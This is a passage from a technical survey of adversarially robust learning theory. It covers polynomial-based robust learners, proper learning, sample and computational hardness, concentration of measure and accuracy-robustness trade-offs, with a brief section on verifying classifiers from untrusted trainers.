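2. Find four thresholds and weights w₁, …, w₄ whose weighted average is about as good as the average of all the points. By Carathéodory's theorem, four points are always enough in three dimensions.
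3. Choose a random direction u, and cut the space perpendicular to u into four slabs that contain shares w₁, …, w₄ of a Gaussian distribution.
4. In slab i, threshold the polynomial at tᵢ and apply the local corrector.

The number of slabs must be small because points near a cut are unprotected. With ε = 0.1, using all the thresholds would require 10,000 slabs, whereas four slabs need only three cuts.

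The slabs must also divide the mistakes in the right proportions. If all the mistakes of the first threshold fell in the first slab, the combined classifier would make them all. A random direction avoids this in high dimensions, because almost any sizeable set is nearly Gaussian when projected onto it. The main exception is a set whose mean is far from the centre in that direction. The algorithm therefore estimates the means of eight sets, the mislabelled and the robust points for each threshold, and chooses a direction u perpendicular to all eight means.

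The resulting classifier has ordinary risk at most opt + O(ε) and boundary volume O(r + ε). The running time is d^Õ(1/ε²), the same as for polynomial regression without robustness, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

Reducing r below ε does not improve this theorem's guarantee, because of the ε in the boundary volume. The random direction also requires ε ≥ d^(−1/7), so ε = 0.1 requires at least ten million coordinates. For MNIST, which has 784 pixels, the smallest permitted ε is 0.39.

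### A larger class and a direct constraint

In November 2026, Lange and colleagues removed both limitations for Gaussian data and extended the result far beyond halfspaces. Their class C_K contains every decision set whose boundary volume is at most Kr at all radii r. For a halfspace, K is 0.8. The thin band that the local corrector erased in the previous section has two flat boundaries, so it belongs to the class with K = 1.6. A method that works for this whole class therefore cannot rely on the corrector.

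A more direct approach is to limit how much the polynomial varies within reach of the adversary. Let the oscillation of p at x be its highest value minus its lowest value in the ball of radius r around x. If p ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 in the ball, thresholds between these values give the ball two different labels, and all others give it one. The share of dangerous thresholds is the oscillation, 0.3. Averaging over the data shows that

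average boundary volume over all thresholds = average oscillation of p.

A polynomial with a small loss and an average oscillation of O(Kr) would therefore be enough. The oscillation is convex in the coefficients of p, but computing it requires finding the maximum of a polynomial over a ball, which is NP-hard in the worst case. TRADES has a similar second term and estimates it with an attack, which can miss the maximum.

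Limiting the slope of p everywhere would be easy to check but would make p too inaccurate, because an accurate function must be steep near the boundary and flat elsewhere. For a halfspace through the centre of the Gaussian, for example, a function with slope at most 0.8 needs a ramp at least 1.25 wide to rise from 0 to 1, and the best such ramp has an average loss of about 12%.

### The extra coordinate

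Lange and colleagues solve this problem by fitting a polynomial Q(x, a) with one more coordinate than the data. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the idea. The slice a = 0 is the predictor, and the other slices bound its values nearby. For a decision set A, the ideal function of this kind is

- for a ≥ 0: 1 if x lies within a of A, and 0 otherwise;
- for a < 0: 1 if the whole ball of radius |a| around x lies in A, and 0 otherwise.

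As a increases, the set where this function equals 1 grows from a shrunken version of A to A itself and then to an enlarged version. For each point x, the function's value at a = r minus its value at a = −r is 1 if the adversary can change the label of x and 0 if not, so the average of this difference over x equals the boundary volume.

The training data show which side of the boundary a point is on but not how far away the boundary is. A constraint on the derivatives of Q supplies the missing link. In its ideal form, the program is:

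- Minimize the average of |Q(x, 0) − y|.
- Keep the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) at O(Kr).
- At every point, require ‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

Here ∇ₓQ is the gradient with respect to the original coordinates. Under the last constraint, moving x a small distance in any direction cannot change Q by more than raising a by the same distance does. A polynomial that is steep in x must then also be steep in a, and the second constraint limits how much it can rise in a on average. The program is convex.

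To see why the outer slices bound the predictor, let x′ be any point within distance r of x, and follow a straight path from (x, r) to (x′, 0):

1. Take r units of time for the journey. The x part moves at speed at most 1, and a falls from r to 0 at speed 1.
2. The movement in x can raise Q at a rate of at most ‖∇ₓQ‖, and the fall in a lowers it at the rate ∂Q/∂a.
3. By the constraint, the net rate is never positive. Integrating along the path gives Q(x′, 0) ≤ Q(x, r).
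4. On the path from (x, −r) to (x′, 0), a rises instead, and the same argument gives Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(x′, 0).

Every value of the predictor in the ball lies between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r). If the threshold falls outside this "danger interval", every point in the ball gets the same label. This test takes two evaluations of the polynomial instead of a search over the ball.

For the halfspace x₁ ≥ 0, the smooth function Q(x, a) = Φ(10(x₁ + a)) satisfies the constraint, where Φ is again the normal distribution function. Its slopes in x₁ and a are equal. With r = 0.05, a point at x₁ = 0.3 has a danger interval from 0.994 to 0.9998, so almost any threshold is safe. At x₁ = 0.02 the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.76. The average width is 4.0%, about the same as the boundary volume of the halfspace, and the average loss is only 3.2%. At the boundary the slope is 4, five times the limit that would have been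 needed everywhere without the extra coordinate.

### Why the constraint needs slack

Φ is not a polynomial, and Lange and colleagues could not show that an accurate polynomial satisfies the derivative constraint at every point. They start from the ideal function for a good decision set and average it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in all d + 1 coordinates. The averaged function is smooth and satisfies the constraint exactly. They then expand it in Hermite polynomials, a standard basis for Gaussian data, and keep only the terms up to degree k, which introduces small violations of the constraint.

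The program therefore allows an average squared violation of up to β, where the violation at a point is max(0, ‖∇ₓQ‖ − ∂Q/∂a). But the violation could still be large at a few points, and an adversary could look for those. To prevent this, the algorithm smooths the fitted polynomial Q with Gaussian noise and uses the result, P, as the predictor. The objective and the limit on the average width also apply to P.

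Smoothing helps because the noise clouds around neighbouring points overlap. If S is the smoothed squared violation at (x, 0), the violation of P anywhere within distance r of x, for offsets between −r and r, is at most

√S · exp(r²/σ²).

This is at most 1 if S is below exp(−2r²/σ²). The program makes β small enough for this to hold for all but a share Kr/4 of the data. A violation of 1 along a path that takes r units of time can shift the bound by at most r. The danger interval becomes

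P(x, −r) − r to P(x, r) + r,

which is only slightly wider, and the remaining points add at most Kr/4 to the boundary volume.

The exponential also explains how the running time depends on r. With σ = 0.05, S must be below about 0.0003 at r = 0.1, but below 10⁻¹³ at r = 0.2. The degree follows from two requirements:

- Smoothing changes a function in C_K by about Kσ on average, so σ must be of order ε/K.
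- The part of the expansion above degree k shrinks roughly like exp(−σ²k/2), and it has to be small compared with exp(−r²/σ²). This takes a degree of order 1/σ² + r²/σ⁴, up to logarithms.

Substituting ε/K for σ gives k = Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴). The condition on the boundary volume must hold at all radii because the algorithm works at scale σ as well as at r.

### Rounding with three thresholds

One random threshold is usually enough to achieve a risk of O(opt + ε). By Markov's inequality, at least four fifths of all thresholds have both an error and a boundary volume of at most ten times their respective averages. To achieve a risk of opt + O(ε), the algorithm has to combine thresholds again. It needs only three this time, because it tracks only two quantities, the error and the share of points whose danger interval contains the threshold.

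Lange and colleagues make the new partition with cuts perpendicular to the first coordinate axis, instead of relying on a random direction. Each of the three thresholds has a set of mislabelled points and a set of endangered points, and the three parts of the partition must divide all six sets in the right proportions. A theorem by Stromquist and Woodall on dividing several quantities along a circle implies that at most 24 parallel cuts can do this exactly. This works in any dimension, so the condition ε ≥ d^(−1/7) is no longer needed.

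The drawback is a larger constant. Each cut can add 0.8r to the boundary volume, so 24 cuts can add about 19r. For a halfspace at r = 0.01, that would be 19%, compared with 0.8% for the halfspace alone. Searching for the cuts takes about N²⁵ steps with N sample points, or 10⁷⁵ steps when N is 1,000. These are bounds from the proof, and a practical version might need far fewer cuts.

### The theorem and the classes it covers

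Let opt_K be the lowest ordinary risk in C_K, for K ≥ 1. For standard Gaussian inputs and any labels, Lange and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns, with high probability, a classifier with

- an ordinary risk of at most opt_K + ε,
- a boundary volume of O(Kr),
- a running time of d^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴).

If Kr is at most of order ε, the second term in the exponent is no larger than the first, and the running time is d^Õ(K²/ε²). This matches the time for learning the same class without robustness, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Ignoring constants and logarithms, when K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two terms are equal at r = 0.1, and the second is 100 times the first at r = 1.

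Setting ε = Kr gives a classifier with adversarial risk at most opt_K + O(Kr) in time d^Õ(1/r²). No member of C_K has adversarial risk below opt_K, so the classifier's adversarial risk exceeds the best in the class by at most O(Kr).

The table gives K for several classes and compares the running time when Kr = O(ε) with lower bounds for agnostic learning. The lower bounds apply even to learners that ignore robustness. They hold in the statistical query model, where a learner sees approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples.

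| Class | K | Running time | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | 0.8 | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Ω(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | O(√log m) | d^Õ(log m/ε²) | d^Ω(log m/log log m + 1/ε²) |
| Any combination of m halfspaces | O(m) | d^Õ(m²/ε²) | d^Ω(m²/ε²) |
| Convex sets | O(d^¼) | d^Õ(√d/ε²) | 2^Ω(√d + log d/ε²) |
| All of C_K | K | d^Õ(K²/ε²) | d^Ω(K²/ε²) |

For an intersection of m halfspaces, K is much lower than the 0.8m that adding up the faces would give, because faces near the centre cut each other off and distant faces have little data around them. Neither reduction applies to the sign of a product of m coordinates, so its K is about 0.8m. The learner can therefore still return a classifier as fragile as the sign of a product of 100 coordinates if the user sets K to 80. Setting K to 1 rules this out, up to the constant in O(Kr).

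For C_K as a whole, the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithms in the exponent, so requiring robustness adds little to the running time when Kr is small compared with ε. At the largest useful radius, r = 1/K, the running time rises to d^Õ(K²/ε⁴), and no one knows whether a faster algorithm exists. For intersections and convex sets, the upper and lower bounds still differ even at small radii.

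### Proper learners

A proper learner returns a classifier from the class it is compared against, so it needs no robustness constraint if every classifier in that class is robust. For halfspaces and Gaussian data, this gives the 0.8r bound with no hidden constant and requires no cuts.

Searching directly for the best halfspace is difficult because the problem is not convex. Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first proper agnostic learner for halfspaces under Gaussian data with a running time comparable to that of polynomial regression, d^O(1/ε⁴). When Lange and Vasilyan published their algorithm in 2025, accepting an improper classifier still saved a factor of about 1/ε² in the exponent. Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026) removed that advantage for Gaussian data in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, which shows how to learn a single halfspace properly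 in time d^O(1/ε²). For this task, their algorithm has a stronger robustness guarantee than Lange and Vasilyan's, with practically the same running time.

They also give a proper learner for arbitrary combinations of m halfspaces. Its running time is

d^O(m² log(1/ε)/ε²) + (m/ε)^O(m³/ε^2.5),

ignoring the dependence on the failure probability. The second term does not depend on d but is enormous even for small m. The robustness it inherits is also only as good as the class. The sign of a product of m coordinates is a combination of m halfspaces, so a proper learner may return it.

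Improper learning still has an advantage when the class is too narrow to fit the data. Suppose the true label is 1 inside a ball around the centre that contains half the data. In high dimensions, every halfspace then misclassifies nearly half of the points, so a proper learner of halfspaces must do so too. The ball has K of about 1.1, so the algorithm for C_K can bring the ordinary risk close to zero.

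Much faster proper learners exist if the error may be a multiple of opt. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a halfspace with risk at most C·opt + ε, for a fixed constant C, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The inputs may follow any log-concave distribution that has a density, and the learner need not know its mean or covariance. The guarantee is useful when a halfspace fits the labels almost perfectly, but if opt is 10% and C is 5 or more, it is no better than guessing. Under Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and colleagues can get the factor arbitrarily close to 1 in polynomial time, but only for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre.

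The inherited robustness also depends on the scale of the data. If the inputs have standard deviation s in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, the boundary volume can be of order r/s. A small s makes the halfspace less robust, though it does not slow Zheng's algorithm.

### When the trainer is not trusted

A user may buy a classifier from someone who has hidden a weakness in it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm outputs a classifier of a fixed form, which makes checking possible. Their verifier takes the classifier and an input x, and always rejects if some point within r of x gets a different label. If the trainer used the algorithm, the verifier accepts all but an O(r + ε) fraction of inputs.

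The verifier has to estimate noise sensitivity without random errors that an adversary could exploit. This is possible if P = BPP, a widely believed conjecture that deterministic algorithms can replace efficient randomized ones. Otherwise the user can supply the random numbers and accept a small chance that the check is unsound. In either case the verifier does not check accuracy, so the user has to test it separately.

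Another defence is to replace the suspect classifier using the algorithm for C_K. The user draws new Gaussian inputs, labels them with the suspect classifier and trains the replacement on these labelled inputs. The replacement has a boundary volume of O(Kr) regardless of what the original contained, and it gives nearly the same labels if the original is close to a member of C_K. Unlike testable sanitization, this defence keeps the full radius r, but it requires Gaussian inputs and a complete training run.

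### The distance to real data

The exponents alone rule out applying the method directly to images. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the degree is of order 100, and a polynomial of that degree in the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and the extra coordinate has about 10¹³⁴ coefficients. Even with ten inputs and ε = 0.2, the polynomial has degree 25 and about 600 million coefficients. These estimates ignore the constants and logarithms in the theorem. The lower bounds suggest that no program of the same kind can avoid such growth for the whole class. A practical method would have to use more structure in the data or accept a weaker guarantee.

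The Gaussian assumption is a separate obstacle. Lange and colleagues extend their theorem to isotropic distributions that are strongly log-concave, which roughly means that the density falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian of some known width. The extension depends on an approximation result that Bizeul and Klartag announced in September 2026. The extension still excludes data in several clusters, although a classifier could place its boundary in the gaps between them, where the boundary volume would be almost zero.

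Rescaling images can give every direction variance 1, but it cannot make the images Gaussian. It also changes the meaning of r, because the guarantee covers only changes of length r after rescaling. Rescaling stretches the directions in which images vary little, so a small change to the original image can become a large one in the new coordinates.

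## What data, computation and geometry rule out

Some of the difficulty of learning robust classifiers may be unavoidable. The training data may not determine a robust classifier, finding one may take too much computation, or the distribution may not allow one.

### Learning with no assumption about the distribution

A class of classifiers is robustly PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if some finite number of samples, the same for every data distribution, is enough for a learner to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose adversarial risk is within ε of the best in the class. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, studied which classes have this property.

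Without an adversary, a class of classifiers is learnable exactly when its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that members of the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces in d dimensions, it is d + 1. A learner for a class with finite VC dimension can pick any member that makes the fewest errors on a large sample.

Choosing a classifier from the class with the fewest errors under attack on the sample can fail even if the class has VC dimension 1. Suppose there are 30 points whose balls of radius r do not overlap. For every choice of 10 of these points, the class contains one classifier, which gives label 0 to one exceptional point in each of the 10 balls and label 1 to everything else. No two classifiers share an exceptional point. The VC dimension is 1 because two exceptional points of the same classifier always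 get equal labels, and two from different classifiers never both get label 0.

Suppose the data are uniformly distributed over 20 of the 30 points, all with true label 1. The classifier whose exceptional points lie in the other 10 balls has zero adversarial risk. But a learner with 10 samples has seen at most half of the 20 points and can only guess which unseen points are among the 20. Every classifier in the class is vulnerable at 10 of the 30 points, so for some choice of the 20 points the learner's expected adversarial risk is at least ¼. Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions of every size into a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any fixed number of samples.

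A majority vote of any three different members solves the 30-point example. No two members share an exceptional point, so the vote gives label 1 everywhere. The vote is not a member of the class, so only an improper learner may return it.

### Inflate, boost, compress

Montasser and colleagues prove that a suitable vote exists for every class with finite VC dimension. If some member of the class has zero adversarial risk, their algorithm works as follows:

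1. Inflate: replace every training point with its whole ball, and give all points in the ball the label of the training point.
2. For every group of n training points, where n is of the order of the VC dimension, find a member of the class that labels all n balls correctly. This gives a finite list of classifiers. If all of them treat two inflated points alike, keep only one of the two, so that a finite set of points remains.
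3. Boost: give the remaining points weights, pick a classifier from the list whose weighted error is below ⅓, raise the weights of the points it mislabels, and repeat. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every point.
4. Compress: keep a small selection of the chosen classifiers that still has a correct majority everywhere, and output its vote.

The third step can always be completed. Standard learning theory guarantees that, for any weighting, there are n points such that every member that labels all of them correctly has a weighted error below ⅓.

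The last step ensures that the vote works on new inputs. The final vote depends on only k of the m training points, and the rest serve as a test set. If no attack on the training points succeeds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the adversarial risk is at most

(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

With k = 100 and δ = 1%, this bound is 9.3% for 10,000 samples and 1.2% for 100,000.

The number k is on the order of the VC dimension times the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers swapped. For halfspaces, the dual dimension is proportional to the VC dimension, but for some classes it is exponentially larger. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) still describes the required sample as sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. Computation is a greater obstacle. With a VC dimension of 10 and 1,000 samples, the second step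 alone requires solving about 10³⁰ training problems, ignoring constants. Montasser and colleagues concede that their algorithm may be impractical, but they see it as a reason to try ensembles of classifiers.

The same technique reduces the data needed when the adversary has q possible perturbations per input. An earlier bound by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour grew like q log q, while the new bound grows only slightly faster than log q. If the adversary can raise, lower or leave each of ten coordinates, q is 59,049 and its natural logarithm is about 11.

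*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that proper learning does work if two VC dimensions are finite: that of the class, and that of the regions where the adversary can change the label that a classifier in the class assigns. For a halfspace, this region is a band between two parallel flat boundaries, so the condition holds. The paper suggests that it holds for most natural classes. In the 30-point example, a region can consist of separate patches around any 10 of the points, and no single limit on the second dimension holds for all larger versions of the example.

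### Robustness can need more data

In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues gave an example in which learning a robust classifier takes more data than learning an accurate one. For two well-separated Gaussian classes in d dimensions, a single sample is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that resists maximum-norm attacks takes about √d samples, up to a logarithmic factor.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, showed that the extra data needed for robustness is often limited. If the data come from one of N known distributions, each of which has a robust classifier, a learner with unlimited computing time can find a good classifier by testing all N under attack on about log N samples. Schmidt's example has about 2ᵈ possible distributions, so a number of samples proportional to d is enough. For data generated by a neural network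 with unknown weights, the number of samples needed grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers.

If the learner knows only that the label probabilities vary smoothly, even log N can grow exponentially with the dimension. Zhang and colleagues, whose two-sided bound relates adversarial risk to boundary volume, calculated the best possible rates for this case. They assume that the inputs fill the d-dimensional unit cube, with a density between two positive bounds, and that η(x), the probability of label 1 at x, has smoothness β. If β = 1, the slope of η is bounded, and a smaller β allows sharper changes. They also assume that the share of the data where η is within t of ½ is at most of order t^α.

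If αβ < 1, the lowest excess Rᵣ(A) − L that a learner can guarantee for all such distributions is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term is the usual error from having only n samples, and the second is the error the adversary adds. With ten coordinates, β = 1 and α = ½, the sum is n^(−1/8) + r^(3/4). At r = 0.01 the second term is 0.032, and the first falls to that level only at n = 10¹², ignoring constants. If αβ > 1, the second term is of order r.

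The smoothness of η may also differ between coordinates. The first term then depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness levels, while the second depends only on the least smooth coordinate. Extra smoothness in the other coordinates can reduce the amount of data needed, but it does not change the order of the second term, which comes from the adversary.

### Erase or keep

The second term comes from a choice that every classifier has to make. Suppose η rises above ½ and falls below it again on an interval of width h, by an amount of order h^β. The classifier has two options:

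- Erase the feature by giving the whole interval one label. This adds about h^β · h = h^(β+1) to the ordinary risk.
- Keep both labels. The adversary can then change the label on a stretch of length about r, which costs about r however narrow the feature is.

Erasing is better when the width h is below r^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 and r = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1, so erasing can be better even for features five times as wide as those an opening removes. The assumption about α allows about h^(αβ−1) such features, or about three in this case. Each contributes about 0.01 to the total of 0.032.

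Zhang and colleagues' learner divides the cube into boxes, fits a polynomial to the labels in each box and thresholds it at ½. When η is equally smooth in all directions, the boxes are at least about r^(1/(β+1)) wide, so the classifier smooths over most details not worth keeping. A practical version chooses the box sizes by comparing their error under attack on held-out data. On 569 breast cancer cases described by three features, its average error over radii from 0 to 0.08 was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for PGD training and 8.9% for adversarial pruning with nearest neighbours.

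The second term does not contain n, so more data cannot reduce it. In the worst case, it is of the order of Lᵣ − L, the part of the excess that no algorithm can remove. However, the result assumes that the data have no gaps. If the classes lie more than 2r apart, Lᵣ and L are both zero.

### Hiding a robust classifier in secret directions

Even when a robust classifier exists and the data determine it, there may be no efficient algorithm for finding it. Bubeck and colleagues proved that this can happen in the statistical query model, which covers most known learning methods, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent.

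Their construction hides the difference between the classes in k secret directions. In all other directions, both classes follow a standard Gaussian. In each secret direction, the data cluster around a row of separate values, and the values for class 1 lie between those for class 0. The clusters are arranged so that the first m moments, such as the mean and the variance, match those of a Gaussian. The clusters of the two classes are about 1/√m apart in each secret direction, so the k directions together separate the classes by about √(k/m). Someone who knows the directions can therefore classify robustly.

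A learner who does not know the secret directions can hardly tell the data from pure Gaussian noise. Each query reveals a difference for only a tiny fraction of the possible secret directions, so the number of queries needed is exponential in a power of d. With unlimited computing time, a number of samples proportional to d would be enough.

Even ordinary learning is hard in the construction so far, so Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate that is 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1. An ordinary learner can read the label from this coordinate, but an adversary with a radius above ρ can erase the difference, leaving only the secret directions to help identify the class. The construction is consistent with the previous section's algorithm for Gaussian inputs because its inputs are not Gaussian in the secret directions.

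Nearest neighbours does not fit the statistical-query model, but Bubeck and colleagues expect it to fail too, because the distances from a new point to the two classes have almost the same distribution. They also note that the few known problems that are hard for statistical queries but easy for other algorithms all involve linear equations over finite fields.

### Hardness from cryptography

The separation holds for every efficient learner under standard cryptographic assumptions. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random string. In a task by Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn, an input of class 0 is the bit 0 followed by the generator's output, and an input of class 1 is the bit 1 followed by a random string. The learner can read the label from the first bit, but if the adversary can change that bit,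 the learner has to distinguish the generator's output from a random string, which no efficient algorithm can do.

A robust classifier still exists because this generator has a trapdoor, a secret that makes its output recognizable. But the classifier undoes the adversary's changes by trying every possible combination, so it is efficient only against a fixed number of changed bits. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) removes this weakness with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that the classifier can restore changed bits. The new classifier is efficient even if the adversary changes an eighth of all bits, yet no efficient learner can find a robust classifier that does better than chance. The result assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

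They also construct tasks in which every robust classifier is itself too slow to run, so no training method could produce a usable one. This result needs no cryptographic assumption, only the existence of functions that efficient algorithms cannot compute on typical inputs.

All the known tasks that are hard to learn robustly are artificial. Each combines an obvious clue that the adversary can erase with a puzzle designed to be unsolvable. Bubeck and colleagues call extending these results to natural distributions the most important open question. Degwekar and colleagues argue that such tasks are unlikely to occur naturally, because they also prove the converse result that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn yields a one-way function, a basic building block of cryptography. They would be very surprised if ordinary image classification yielded one.

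The converse uses a strict definition of hardness, in which one efficient adversary must defeat every efficient learner. A natural task could be hard in a weaker sense, with a different attack defeating each learner, and yield no cryptography.

Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a task and a classifier for which adversarial examples are common, but attackers with limited computing power rarely find them. For most inputs, no certificate could prove this classifier robust, even though it would resist most realistic attacks.

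### Concentration of measure

On some distributions, every set of noticeable size lies close to almost all the data. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. For a standard Gaussian distribution, halfspaces grow least of all sets of the same probability when enlarged. If a set has probability a, then enlarging it by r in Euclidean distance raises its probability to at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + r),

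where Φ is again the normal distribution function. Let the set be the region where a classifier is wrong, with a = 1%. The adversary can then move at least 37% of all inputs into this region at r = 2, and at least 95% at r = 4. In 784 dimensions a typical input has length 28, so even the larger move is only a seventh of its length.

This argument counts an attack as successful if the classifier's label differs from the true label of the moved input, rather than that of the original. The bound does not apply to a classifier that is never wrong, because it has no error region.

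Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, extend the idea to images. They assume that a generator turns a Gaussian vector of d coordinates into an image, and that moving the vector by s changes the image by at most Ls. If no class contains more than half the images, the share of images whose label an adversary with radius r can change is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−r²/(2L²)).

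At r = 2L, this is 83%. A typical image has a length of about √d in suitable units, so the perturbation is small relative to the image if L is much smaller than √d. The bound covers any change of label, so it applies even to the labels that people give. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if human vision is robust, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional input can describe natural images.

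In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) avoid assumptions about natural images by considering all possible images. If a class contains at most half of all 224 by 224 pixel colour images, an adversary can change the label of about 98% of the images in it by altering 584 of an image's 150,528 colour values. However, nearly all possible images look like random static, so the result implies little about photographs. Dai and Gifford also show that a classifier that compares an image's total brightness with a threshold is as robust as possible, up to a constant factor.

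### Searching for the region that grows least

Such bounds matter only if real images are concentrated enough, which has to be tested empirically. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for error regions that contain a given share of the images but take in as few additional images as possible when enlarged by r. For maximum-norm attacks, they selected the images with the closest neighbours, grouped them into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. The error region is everything outside the boxes, so it stays away from the densest groups of images.

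The table compares the regions they found with trained networks. The last row is the record network from the RobustBench leaderboard.

| Data and radius | Region or network | Error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | region found | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | network of Mądry and colleagues | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | larger region found | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | network of Mądry and colleagues | 12.70% | 52.96% |
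| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | smaller region found | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | record network | 6.4% | 24.7% |

On MNIST, the network's error under attack was close to the share of images in the expanded region. On CIFAR-10, it was almost 24 percentage points higher, so concentration alone could not explain the network's failures. The gap was also large for Euclidean attacks. On MNIST at r = 1.5, a region with 1.08% of the images expanded to cover 2.12%, while a network with 1.00% error failed on 20% of images under attack.

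The record network has since reduced the CIFAR-10 gap to about 7 points. Part of the remaining gap may come from attacked images that no longer fit their original label. These images count as errors for the network, but the region's figures include only images that the adversary can move into the region. The search may also have missed regions that grow even less, so concentration may explain less than the table suggests. However, the region contains the errors of a hypothetical classifier that is right everywhere else, and Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that training such a classifier could be very difficult or even infeasible.

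### How data can escape the bound

Concentration bounds apply only to data that are spread out. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, show that a robust classifier can exist only if the data of at least one class lie mostly in a set of tiny volume. If the inputs are scaled to fit in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, the points that are safe at radius r fill at most about e^(−nr) of the ball's volume. For n = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, and r = 0.01, that fraction is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

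A robust classifier exists if the classes occupy separate sets that hardly overlap after enlargement by 2r. Small volume alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small set. In one example, the data lie on a high-dimensional sphere. Points of class 1 lie at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 from a pole, and points of class 2 are spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the classes. At r = 0.01, the adversary can cause errors only on the 10% of class 1 closest to the cut and on practically none of class 2, because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere is far from the pole. If the classes are equally common, the adversarial risk is about 5%.

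This shows that concentration does not rule out robust classifiers in general. It does not give a way to find them, and Pal and colleagues note that their result is compatible with the computational separations.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Robust CIFAR-10 networks are on average about 8 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that such a loss is unavoidable for some data. In its example, the label is +1 or −1, and one coordinate equals the label with a probability of, say, 95% and otherwise has the opposite sign. Many other coordinates are Gaussian, with means shifted slightly towards the label.

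Suppose there are 100 such weak coordinates with variance 1 and means of +0.3 or −0.3. A classifier that adds them up errs 0.13% of the time. At a maximum-norm radius of 0.6, the adversary can reverse all 100 means, raising the error rate to 99.87%. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate errs 5% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.6 is too small to flip that coordinate's sign.

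No classifier can be both very accurate on unattacked points and robust to the attack. After the attack, a point of class +1 with a correct strong coordinate looks exactly like an unattacked point of class −1 with an incorrect one. A very accurate classifier has to label those unattacked points −1, so it mislabels the attacked points.

Morris and colleagues later described this result as a statement about linear classifiers, but *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) describes it as one about any classifier, and the argument above does not use linearity. The result does not contradict the theorem of Morris and colleagues that optimal robust boundaries stay within order r of a smooth Bayes boundary. The constant in that bound typically grows with the dimension, so the theorem guarantees little at r = 0.6 in 101 dimensions. The theorem also requires continuous densities, and the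 strong coordinate does not have one.

Nakkiran's *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) does restrict the class. For a particular task, every linear classifier satisfies

adversarial risk + (ordinary risk)^γ ≥ 1

for some γ > 0. If γ were 0.1, a linear classifier with an ordinary risk of 1% would have an adversarial risk of at least 37%. Nakkiran blames the simplicity of the classifiers, not robustness itself. The task with the secret directions is an extreme case: a linear classifier that reads the extra coordinate is accurate but fragile, while the robust and accurate classifier is much more complicated.

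*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic for image benchmarks either, because images of different classes are far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate and robust. The paper acknowledges that distances within the data sets do not guarantee that images are this far apart across the whole distribution.

Where labels are uncertain near the boundary, a trade-off can exist even for unrestricted classifiers. Zhang and colleagues limit the ordinary excess risk that a learner may have and calculate the best adversarial excess it can then guarantee. With β = 1, α = ½, r = 0.01 and unlimited data, the results are as follows, again ignoring constants:

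| Allowed ordinary excess | Best adversarial excess |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

A very accurate classifier has to keep narrow features that a robust one would erase. With finite data, a learner with the best rate for ordinary risk can therefore fail to achieve the best rate for adversarial risk. The difference may be small. In a one-dimensional example, it is a factor of about n^(1/24) for n samples, or about 1.8 for a million samples.

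### When the radius exceeds what the labels allow

Robustness can also cause errors if r is so large that the adversary can change an image's true class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues edited MNIST images by hand to make people see a different digit. The edits succeeded for 88% of the images within a maximum-norm radius of 0.4 and for 26% within 0.3.

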